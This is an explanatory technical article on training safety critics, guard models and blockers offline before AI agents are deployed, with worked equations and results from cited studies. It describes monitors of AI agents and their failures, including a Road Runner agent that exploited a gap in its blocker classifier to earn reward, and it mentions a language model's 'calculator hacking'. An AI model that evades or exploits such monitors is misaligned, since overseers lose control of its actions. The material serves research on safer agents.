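# Training safety components offline, before an AI agent is deployed

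## Why safety estimates are learned before deployment

An AI agent observes a situation, chooses an action and then observes the result. Examples include a robot arm, the controller of a data centre's cooling plant, and a language model that can send emails and edit files. Some agents are deployed with a *safety component*, which is a learned part, separate from the agent's task objective, that estimates danger and limits what the agent does. Engineers often train this component on *offline data*, a set of records from past operation, staged trials or a simulator that is fixed before training begins. The component can then estimate danger as soon as the agent is deployed.

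The reason for learning safety estimates before deployment is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, explain that an agent with no prior knowledge and no internal model of its surroundings will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received a bad result. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, point out that even with a carefully designed penalty, an agent has to break a limit often enough for the penalty to affect its estimates of earlier steps. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) calls it likely impossible to learn complex skills without any failures. In simulated robot tasks, its method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier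 methods, but did not eliminate them.

The agent also doesn't reliably stop causing catastrophes after being penalized for them. Saunders and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong, counting it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came near the bottom of the screen. They gave one agent a penalty larger than anything it could earn in a whole game. Its catastrophe rate fell, then levelled off above zero. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting: once the agent plays well, catastrophes drop out of its recent experience, and further training overwrites what the network had learned about them. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

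The alternative is to learn from failures that do less harm or have already happened, and to carry that knowledge over to deployment. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) lists some possible sources: a setting with a person present, a robot that moves slowly, a simulator, or records of incidents such as car accidents. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 simulated episodes of purely random actions per task, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

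Srinivasan and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on hand-written safety rules: it is easy to see that a robot has fallen over, but much harder to specify in advance which postures and speeds lead to a fall. A model can instead learn these warning signs from what happened before labeled falls. Simulation can provide some of these examples safely, but Saunders and colleagues note that people cannot be simulated accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

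### The constrained decision problem

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the angles of the joints, the position of the parts and where the nearest worker is standing. The *action* is the next motor command. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be partly random. The *reward* is a number that measures progress on the task. The *cost* is a second number, often just 0 or 1, that marks a state or action as harmful and that designers keep separate from the reward.

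The standard way to put these together is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs that policy $\pi$ would produce. The goal is to maximise expected reward among policies whose expected cost is at most $d$. A system can have several costs, each with its own limit.

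An exercise in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. One earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the other earns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy for its higher reward, but the constraint rules it out because its cost exceeds the limit. Subtracting a penalty from the reward does not reliably enforce the limit, because an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to earn more than 100 by doing so.

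How much harm the limit $d$ allows depends on how costs are added up. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the theory usually discounts costs, while many practical tasks limit the plain sum over an episode, and that the limit has to be on the same scale as the sum. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 on 25 evenly spaced steps out of 1,000. The plain sum is 25, but with $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted sum is only about 2.5. An engineer who sets the limit at 25 based on the plain sum, but trains against the discounted sum, allows roughly ten times the intended harm.

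A limit on an average also permits rare disasters. If an episode ends when the agent strikes a worker, a limit of 0.01 strikes per episode on average still allows one strike per hundred episodes. Dalal and colleagues considered this unsuitable for cooling plants and robots. They required each measured quantity, such as a temperature, to stay below its bound in every state the agent visits, both during and after training. This requirement is much stricter, and they could impose it only because, in the systems they had in mind, a correction over one or a few steps is usually enough to avoid trouble.

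The safety limit applies to what the agent will do in the real world. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, evaluates expected cost under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. In the offline formulation of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner also has to work from a static dataset produced by an earlier policy, although the constraint applies to the expected cost of the new policy. Estimating danger before deployment therefore means extrapolating from the earlier policy's data to the new policy's future behavior.

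### Three kinds of component, and the order of the work

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the chance or amount of future failure after a given action in a given state. An action that is harmless in itself can still score badly if it leads towards a later failure, such as a fall.

A *learned safe region* is a set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the classical calculation, in which engineers start from known dynamics and a bound on outside disturbances. When the dynamics are too complicated to write down, engineers can instead learn an approximate boundary for the region from data.

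A *guard model* classifies a language-model agent's input, planned action or record of actions as safe or unsafe. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (2026) takes as input the user's request, the history so far and the proposed tool call. It predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe.

Robots and other control systems usually act on an estimate of danger through a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and changes or replaces it if it looks unsafe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical filter into a monitor that scores the risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over. The learned critic or safe region is part of the monitor. The fallback can also be learned, as a *recovery policy* trained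 only to bring the agent back to safety.

Teams work in much the same order whichever component they choose. For a hospital delivery robot, the engineers first define failure, for example as any contact with a person or an object. They then train the component on data, perhaps a year of logs from an older robot plus some staged near-collisions with dummies. Next they set the *threshold*, the estimated risk above which the system blocks an action, changes it or refers it to a person. They connect the component to the robot's controls, test the combination before release, and update it afterwards as the building and the robot change. The steps are the same for a language-model agent, though the failure might be an email that leaks a confidential file and the data might be labelled tool calls.

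### Frozen, still learning, or removed

Papers on this subject often describe a component as "pre-trained" but put little emphasis on what happens to it later, which can vary a good deal.

Many designers freeze the safety component after training it. Dalal and colleagues trained their safety model once, before the agent began to learn its task, and found that further training brought no benefit. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same learned filter at deployment as during the task policy's training, so the policy has already adapted to having its actions corrected. The agent can still change when the component is frozen. In the fine-tuning procedure of Srinivasan and colleagues, the policy keeps changing while the critic stays fixed after pre-training, so the policy can drift towards actions the critic was never trained on.

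Other approaches let the component keep learning. Safety critics are themselves imperfect learned models, so *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repairs the critic together with the agent as new cases of unsafe behaviour turn up. This allows mistakes to be corrected, but the results of any earlier tests then describe an earlier version of the component.

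In the remaining case, the component shapes the policy only during training, and the engineers then remove it. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues takes roughly this approach: safety estimates guide each policy update, but nothing checks the finished policy's individual actions. Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent still needed such checks after training. They had a classifier block the agent's catastrophic moves in Pong and counted how often the trained agent still attempted one. It made about 0.012 attempts per episode while it continued learning and 0.003 with learning switched off. The rate reached zero only when they also removed the randomness from the policy's choices. In this very simple game, the blocker was therefore unnecessary for a fixed, deterministic policy but still needed for a policy that kept learning. Bista also warns that a policy trained behind a filter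 may come to rely on it, in which case a clean safety record from training is weak evidence of how the policy behaves alone.

### Where the estimates hold

A safety component can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is an unsafe action that it passes as safe, as when the hospital robot turns a corner and hits a trolley. A *false alarm* is a safe action that it flags as unsafe, as when the robot halts for a shadow. Lowering the threshold for flagging an action reduces misses but increases false alarms. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, then raising it until the agent can learn its task. Guard models involve the same trade-off. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *StepGuard* that their guard reduced the mean success rate of attacks on tool-using agents by 77.3% on two benchmarks, while the agents' mean usefulness dropped by 2.8 points. Some attacks still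 succeeded, and false alarms presumably caused some of the lost usefulness.

How often these errors occur depends on the data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations and actions in the training data and those met in deployment. For example, if the hospital lays a polished floor, the robot needs longer to brake than it did in any of the logs. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data contain the states and actions that the deployed agent will produce. If the older robot never went faster than walking pace, its logs contain no fast turns, and collecting more of the same logs will not help with a faster robot. A dataset can differ considerably from deployment and still cover dangerous situations well. Staged near-collisions are unlike an ordinary day on the ward, but a dataset full of them may cover the dangerous moments better than the ordinary logs do.

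A safety component's estimates are reliable only in situations that resemble its training data. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that an agent stays within its risk limit, assuming that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent later encounters. They do not make this assumption in their experiments.

Saunders and colleagues saw the condition hold in one game and fail in another. Their Pong classifier, trained on one agent, blocked every catastrophe attempted by several others, including an agent that had previously earned rewards for causing them. The agents were new, but the danger zone was simple and always looked the same. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level. An early version of the classifier worked well until the agent, after 16 million frames, found a way to score by dying in the top corner of the screen. That position looked unlike the others,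 and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Bad labels were partly responsible, since correcting labels for 20 minutes and retraining the classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 20. But the game had not changed, and the agent itself caused the shift by finding a gap in the classifier as it searched for reward.

Learned safe regions raise a similar concern. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) acknowledges that a learned filter can become unreliable when the system starts in a state unlike its training data, and proposes detecting such cases by checking whether even the fallback action has high uncertainty. *Physical AI* calls for evidence of calibration, coverage, and timing before a learned check is allowed to authorise actions. Calibration means, for example, that about 5% of the actions rated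 at 5% risk end in failure, and timing means that the check finishes before the robot moves.

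## Defining failure and collecting the data

A safety component learns to predict whatever its labels mark as failure, so engineers have to decide what counts as failure before they collect data. They mostly choose among four kinds of label: a measured quantity with a limit, a yes/no flag on an episode, a person's decision to block an action, and a judgment of whether behavior follows a written policy.

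### Labels and what they cost

The easiest way to label failures is to check a sensor reading against a limit, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check 5,000 simulated episodes of highway driving and mark a step as unsafe when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. A program like this can label every step consistently and with very little effort, but it only detects harms that someone has thought to measure. A distance limit cannot distinguish a slow pass beside a parked car from a near miss at speed, and no sensor detects that a hospital robot has frightened a patient.

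Many systems already produce one yes/no failure label per episode, rather than one per step, because a supervisor or an automatic monitor stops the run at the first violation. This label doesn't record how serious the failure was or which earlier actions led to it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, describes binary labels as insufficient for this reason and recommends recording the moments before the failure, when it began, its cause, and any attempt at recovery.

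Gelo and colleagues try to reconstruct some of this detail from the flag alone. They train a model to predict, from the part of an episode seen so far, whether the episode will end in a stop. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, and the last step also gets the remainder, so the costs add up to the original label. Suppose the prediction runs 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 over four steps before the monitor stops the run. The costs are 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.40, so the third step gets the largest share. Gelo and colleagues report that this cut violations roughly fivefold in highway driving and a simulated robot-arm task. Shifting the stop labels by up to 15 steps, or flipping a fifth of them, hurt this method less than simpler ones. However, the costs still reflect correlation, so a step can get a high cost because it tends to occur in risky situations, even if it did nothing to cause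 the stop.

Some harms are easier to recognise than to define. A person can label these without writing a definition, by watching the agent and blocking its bad actions. In the Pong experiment of Saunders and colleagues, this took the person 0.8 seconds per observation on average. More careful judgements take longer. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), labelling a driving sample took about 5.3 seconds, and even some researchers gave noisy labels at first in ambiguous cases. Blocking also requires a task slow enough for a person to step in, and the label doesn't include why the person blocked the action.

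People can instead compare recorded runs, and a model can infer costs from their preferences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) takes this approach and uses offline data to reduce labelling during live training. It assumes that people's answers contain no noise or inconsistency, but the driving labels cast doubt on that assumption.

For language-model agents, harm often depends on rules about authority and privacy that no sensor can measure, so annotators judge a record of the agent's actions against a written policy. Under the guidelines in *OS-Sentinel* (2025), which concerns agents that operate a phone, annotators label a record unsafe if any step breaks the policy, and they mark the first step that does. The guidelines distinguish violations from "safe failures", in which the agent gets stuck or crashes without doing damage. A guard model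 trained on labels that mix the two would learn to flag harmless failures.

People can disagree about how to apply a written policy. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same safe/unsafe verdict on 128 of 160 agent records (80%). Agreement tends to fall as the question gets finer. For *ATBench*, a set of 1,000 synthetic agent records, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to choose among 14 ways an agent can fail, and the annotators agreed 67.3% of the time. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators agreed on 98.6% of flags for tool misuse but gave identical helpfulness scores, from 0 to 3, only 49.6% of the time.

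When an event is rare, high agreement between annotators can also be weak evidence that their labels are reliable. If two annotators each flagged 2% of records at random, they would still agree on about 96% of them, because both would leave nearly all records unflagged.

### When a one-step label is enough

Saunders and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that the agent can avoid at the last moment from those it cannot. In Pong, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. The overseer only has to notice that the next action would cause the catastrophe, and needs no skill at the game. Labeling that one action is enough to train a component to block it. The same applies to an agent about to email a confidential file, because blocking the email prevents the leak.

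By the time the ball is about to pass the paddle in Pong, there is often no move that can reach it, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. A safety component trained to recognise that final moment would raise the alarm too late to prevent the failure. It has to flag the earlier action, but whether that action was dangerous depends on what the agent would have done next, so the component needs a forecast of the agent's behaviour. A delivery robot that enters a corridor too fast to stop presents the same problem, even before it touches anyone.

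People and language models are poor at finding the earlier error by reading a record. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this with coding agents that tried to fix software bugs. They defined the value of a partial run as

$$V(h_t)=\Pr[\text{success}\mid h_t,\pi,\text{remaining steps}],$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. To estimate it, they restored the computer to its exact state at step $t$, let the agent continue many times, and counted the successes. If the value drops sharply at one step, that step did most to lose the task.

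They then asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. Only 7 of 162 labels fell on the decisive step. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 labels that the team checked.

These runs failed at a task but did not cause harm, so the percentages may not carry over to safety labels. The method would also work for harm if "no violation" replaced "success". It takes a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations per failed run, and it requires an environment that engineers can restore exactly. They can do that for a coding agent in an isolated container, but not for a robot on a hospital ward. For most physical systems, engineers have to learn the forecast from recorded outcomes.

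### Learning from a person who blocks actions

The learned blocker goes back to the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues. An untrained agent began to play a slowed-down game while one of the researchers watched every frame for about 4.5 hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The system stored each situation, the proposed action, and whether the researcher had blocked it.

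The researchers then trained an image classifier to imitate these decisions and set its threshold low enough to avoid misses. The classifier took over as the "Blocker", and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. In Pong, the Blocker replaced a bad move with "up". In Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, the Blocker kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, it made the agent choose again.

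Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths on the first level fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but only after the researchers had corrected the labels. The lower rate still means about 100 deaths per million frames.

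In Road Runner and Space Invaders, as in Pong, the catastrophe rates of agents that were penalised but never blocked didn't appear to approach zero. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence than the others because the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the rewards the agent might earn.

All three games were chosen to be favourable, in that catastrophes were avoidable at the last moment and occurred from the start of play. To estimate the labour that harder games would need, Saunders and colleagues wrote the total time $C$ as

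$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe observed, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, however, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If they had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, they estimated at least a year of oversight.

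The formula implies that a careful agent is a poor source of failure data. A careless agent can be a poor source too, if it stays in one place. The Space Invaders agent learned to remain to the left of the left barrier after the first few blocks, so it almost never shot at the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for examples of those shots would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

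In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the human labour by changing the agent that the person watches. Their agent first learned a model of its surroundings, then used the model to compare random plans and carried out the best one. In a small grid world where the agent had to avoid water, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps of this agent's behaviour matched the human's decisions 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on a conventional agent's behaviour.

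The benefit was fewer false alarms. In Prakash and colleagues' own table, their blocker caught an average of 98.0% of the bad actions across the four training-set sizes, compared with 98.5% for the conventional version, although they claim that theirs caught more. With 750 steps of data, it missed 8%. The full system caused 22 catastrophes during training, compared with 157 for a conventional agent with a blocker. Part of that difference came from the agent itself, which caused fewer catastrophes even without a blocker (100 compared with 188).

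### Sources of data and their biases

Ordinary logs cover many everyday situations but few failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. One misbehaviour they tracked, "calculator hacking", occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. At that rate, a team would need to search about 2.8 million conversations to find 1,000 examples. Robot logs often contain even fewer failures, because collectors frequently discard failed runs, as *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* points out.

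Logs also come from an earlier agent. To measure how much this matters, Williams and colleagues took the openings of old conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Their predicted rate of calculator hacking, 1.7 per 100,000, was about 21 times too low. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real one, which can include tools that behave differently. Comparatively little came from changes in what users wrote. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Old logs may therefore be useful for predicting what requests a new model will receive, but unreliable for predicting what happens when it uses its tools.

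Failures staged under supervision are quick to collect. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) steered a robot arm by remote control into failures it was likely to meet on its own. In one task, they pushed a supposedly fragile object into a wall. They also recorded successful runs and recoveries from near-failure. Collecting all three kinds of data took 30 to 60 minutes of human effort per task. The resulting safety components cut failures that needed human help by 73.1% on average while the robot continued learning.

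Staging covers expected failures well but misses unexpected ones. Nobody would have thought to stage the Road Runner agent's deliberate deaths in the top corner of the screen. A person operating the arm may also move it differently from the policy that the component will later supervise.

Collecting data with random actions doesn't require people to imagine the failures in advance, and Dalal and colleagues trained their safety model only on such data. Random actions work best when danger is close to the starting point, because an agent that acts at random will rarely get far enough into a long task to reach the failures that happen there. Gelo and colleagues' method reduced violations whether the logs came from task-trained agents, random agents or a mixture of the two, but their setting was highway traffic, where even a random driver soon gets too close to another car. A useful compromise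 is to add noise to a competent policy. Li and colleagues did this in simulated robot tasks and produced failures similar to those the policy was likely to cause as it explored.

Failures in a simulator are harmless and plentiful, but simulators differ from the real world. Engineers can also create simulated failures on purpose. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, altered successful simulated runs so that, for example, the gripper failed to close or the robot picked up the wrong object. For real recordings, they kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a successful run of one task became a failed run of another. They built more than 36,000 examples of success and failure this way.

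Pacaud and colleagues checked that the mix of invented failures was similar to the mix a robot policy produced on its own, though that policy also ran in the simulator. A better test is whether the data improve detection on real robots. They trained an existing vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2, on the new examples. Its accuracy at spotting failed actions rose by 1 to 6 percentage points on three real-world test sets, and its accuracy at spotting faulty plans rose by 16 to 17 points on two. The gain on plans is less convincing because one of those two test sets contained faulty plans made by the same method as the training data, and the other had only 30 examples.

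World models, which learn to predict the results of actions, can also provide more examples of failure. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) took the robot's movements from recorded failures and transferred them into recordings of successful runs. A world model then generated video of what would happen. For example, if the robot originally dropped a blue reel beside a bin, the new video might show a different reel falling onto a table.

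The researchers generated 75 usable failure clips from 66 real training episodes. A detector trained on the real and generated data caught 33 of 36 failures in a separate session of real recordings, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real data alone. False alarms fell from 5 of 41 clean episodes to none. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and with only 36 failures, one more or one fewer detection changes the rate by almost three percentage points. The clips reuse movements from 23 recorded failures, so they show known failures in new scenes and may not contain any new kind of failure. Reviewers also had to check the generated videos, and they rejected about 10% of them across all of the team's experiments.

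Collecting examples from language-model agents poses a similar problem, since letting an agent delete files or click on phishing links does real damage. *MirrorGuard* (2026) notes that engineers would have to keep restoring the computer from a saved copy, which is impractical for more than 10,000 examples. Many teams therefore have a language model write the whole record of an agent's actions, including what the tools return. This takes few resources, but *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) warns that such records can contain extensive hallucinations.

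Some evidence suggests that synthetic records are useful anyway. When Li, Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on 2,000 of them, its accuracy at judging real agent records rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. They still caution against assuming that their ATBench records have the same distribution as those of deployed agents.

### A checklist for the dataset

Before training a component, a team should be able to answer these questions about its data:

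1. How many separate failures does it contain, and of how many kinds? A robot's fall filmed over 300 frames is one failure. Ten generated versions of the same fall add new settings, but they are still one kind of failure.
2. Does it contain near misses? The component needs safe examples that lie close to the danger, or it may learn to flag anything unusual. Li and colleagues in *ATBench* handle this by writing a safe and an unsafe version of the same scenario.
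3. Who or what produced the actions? The record should name the person, policy, noise setting, simulator or language model behind each episode. Without this, nobody can tell how much of the deployed agent's behaviour the data cover.
4. How well do the labels agree? Two people should label a sample independently, and the team should report agreement separately for the records that either person called unsafe.
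5. Which episodes has the team held back for calibration? These should be real recordings, since the estimated risks have to match how often failures really happen. Whole episodes should stay together, along with anything generated from them, so that copies of a training failure don't end up in the calibration set. Santhosh and colleagues divided their recordings in this way, chose their thresholds on real validation episodes, and kept a separate recording session for the final test.

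## Training a critic to predict future failure

Once a team has labelled records, it can train a safety critic to flag risky actions many steps before a failure. The critic learns to do this through a recursion in which an action's risk depends on the risk of what comes next.

### The recursion and the training loss

Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that an episode ends at its first failure. For a policy $\pi$, the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

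$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses there. In a failed state, the risk is 1. In any other state, it is the average risk of the next state and action, multiplied by the discount $\gamma$. A state where the episode ends safely, such as the goal, has a risk of 0.

Srinivasan and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy this equation. For each recorded step, they compute a target $y$ and reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's score:

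$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],\qquad y=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a').$$

The target depends on a risk estimate for the next step, so the critic learns partly from its own estimates. If the critic $Q$ also supplied the estimate in the target, every update would move the target. That estimate therefore usually comes from a *target network*, $\bar Q$, a delayed copy of the critic. At first, only failed states have a high target. After some training, the actions just before a failure get higher scores, then the actions before those, and so on back through the records.

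The discount determines how early the critic warns of a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues use a default discount of 0.7 and a default threshold of 0.1, so a fall that is certain to happen in six steps scores $0.7^6\approx0.12$ and the filter rejects the action. A fall that is certain to happen in seven steps scores about 0.08, and the action passes. Episodes in their walking task last up to 500 steps, so the score is not the chance of falling at some point in the episode. A discount closer to 1 would give earlier warnings, but the critic would then depend on longer chains of its own estimates.

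### Whose future is the critic predicting?

In this example, a robot moves forward from place A to place B. At B, it can go back to A or go forward again, which leads to a fall with probability 0.2 and otherwise to the goal. In the logs, the robot chose each option at B half the time. The discount is 0.9.

Going forward from B scores $0.9\times0.2=0.18$. Let $x$ be the score for going back. That action leads to A, then to B again, where the logged policy makes the same random choice:

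$$x=0.9\times0.9\times(0.5\times0.18+0.5\,x),\qquad\text{so } x\approx0.12.$$

A threshold of 0.1 therefore rejects both actions. Going back can't cause a fall, but it gets a bad score because the logged policy eventually goes forward afterwards. Under that policy, the robot's true chance of falling is 0.2 whichever action it takes now. Going back scores lower than going forward only because it delays the fall.

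Suppose the engineers compute the critic for a policy that always backs away from B. The equation becomes $x=0.81x$, so going back scores 0, while going forward still scores 0.18. The filter then accepts going back and rejects going forward, so the robot stays safe but moves between A and B forever and never reaches the goal. A threshold of 0.2 would let it go forward, but with a one-in-five chance of falling.

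Each score for going back is correct for a different policy. The score of 0 is useful only if the robot will keep backing away, for example because a recovery policy takes control. If the robot backs away once and then returns to its original policy, it may still fail despite the score of 0.

The example also shows why the discount matters for training. Without it, the equation for the cautious policy would be $x=x$, which every number satisfies, so the critic couldn't learn from the recursion alone that backing away is safe.

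### SQRL: learning in one task, acting in another

Srinivasan and colleagues addressed this problem with SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning), an early system that trains a critic on one task and uses it to protect the agent in another.

In the pre-training phase, the agent practises an easier or safer task in a setting where failures do little harm. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards some randomness, so the agent tries many actions and fails often enough for the critic to learn. But the critic's training data comes from every policy the agent has had, including the near-random one it started with. The critic can therefore rate a careful action as dangerous because the early policy did something reckless soon afterwards, as in the example of going back from B.

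The solution in SQRL is to estimate risk for a policy that the critic itself already restricts. *Masking* sets the probability of every action above the threshold $\epsilon$ to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\propto\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s)&\text{if }Q(s,a)\le\epsilon\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent regularly runs new episodes with the masked policy, and the critic trains on a small store of these recent episodes. In these episodes, the program gives priority to actions that score just below the threshold, because they provide the most information about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

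Srinivasan and colleagues depart from the theory in one respect, drawing the next action from the unmasked policy when they compute the target $y$. They do this because the critic was so pessimistic early in training that masking ruled out most safe actions. The critic they tested therefore only partly estimated the masked policy's risk of future failure.

In the fine-tuning phase, the agent learns the harder task while the trained critic screens its actions. At each step, the program samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and chooses among the rest, favouring actions with a higher probability under the policy. If every action is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest risk. In the experiments, such actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode. The training objective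 also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, which should reduce how often actions have to be masked.

SQRL trains its critic on data the agent collects during pre-training, not on a fixed log. But the critic is trained before the risky task begins, so the experiments still test how well a pre-trained critic transfers to a new task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. In "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal. It can take a narrow bridge between two lava pits or a longer way around them. With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time during fine-tuning.

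In the second task, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second, then had to learn to run at 0.4. With SQRL, it fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, while an agent trained without a critic fell about three times as often. In the third task, a robot hand learned to turn a cube by 90 degrees, then by 135. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method compared, but the critic made it too cautious, so the agent without a critic became better at turning the cube.

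They also tested two thresholds in drunk spider. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the long way around the lava, and with 0.2 it went straight between the pits. As in the A/B example, the lower threshold rules out the direct route and the higher one accepts its risk, but here the agent had a safe way to reach its goal.

The theorem behind SQRL states that every policy produced during fine-tuning will keep its discounted chance of failure within the threshold. It rests on four assumptions:

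1. The critic gives the exact risk for every state and action in its experience.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a failed state does so with a probability greater than the threshold.
3. The pre-training data cover every state and action that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a chance of leading to another safe state.

The second assumption excludes small risks. If each step on a wet floor carries a 2% chance of slipping, the assumption fails at a threshold of 0.1. The fourth assumption is weaker than it may look. It holds in the A/B example because the robot can always go back, but the critic for the logged policy still rejects both actions.

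Coverage is the hardest assumption to defend because fine-tuning is meant to teach the agent something new. A robot running at 0.4 metres per second will reach combinations of joint angles and speeds that it never reached at 0.3. In another version of the walking task, the floor had 25% more friction during fine-tuning. This change means the same action in the same state can have a different result, so even complete coverage of states and actions wouldn't make the old scores exact. Srinivasan and colleagues name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for future work. Such inputs could have caused the falls that remained in their experiments, but so could errors on familiar inputs.

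### Actions missing from the log

Coverage is a more serious problem when the critic learns from a fixed log. Suppose the robot at B can also turn left, over a ledge, but no logged run contains a left turn. Turning left would certainly cause a fall, so the correct score is 0.9. But the training loss only compares scores with targets for logged actions, so no record corrects the score for turning left. The network still returns a score, which depends on how it has fitted the other actions. If that score is 0.02, a threshold of 0.1 lets the robot turn left.

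The error can also spread to actions that the log covers well. If the engineers compute the critic for a new policy that always turns left at B, the target for moving from A to B becomes $0.9\times0.02=0.018$ instead of the correct 0.81. The log might contain thousands of trips from A to B, but each one would train the critic towards the wrong number.

A network can overestimate the risk of an action missing from the log as easily as underestimate it. Underestimates do more damage because a policy that searches for rewarding actions with low risk scores will tend to find the ones scored too low. An agent still learning in a simulator would take such an action, fail, and produce the data to correct the score, but a fixed log never gains that data.

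One remedy is to raise the critic's scores for actions that the policy prefers but the log rarely contains. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* does this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L=\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

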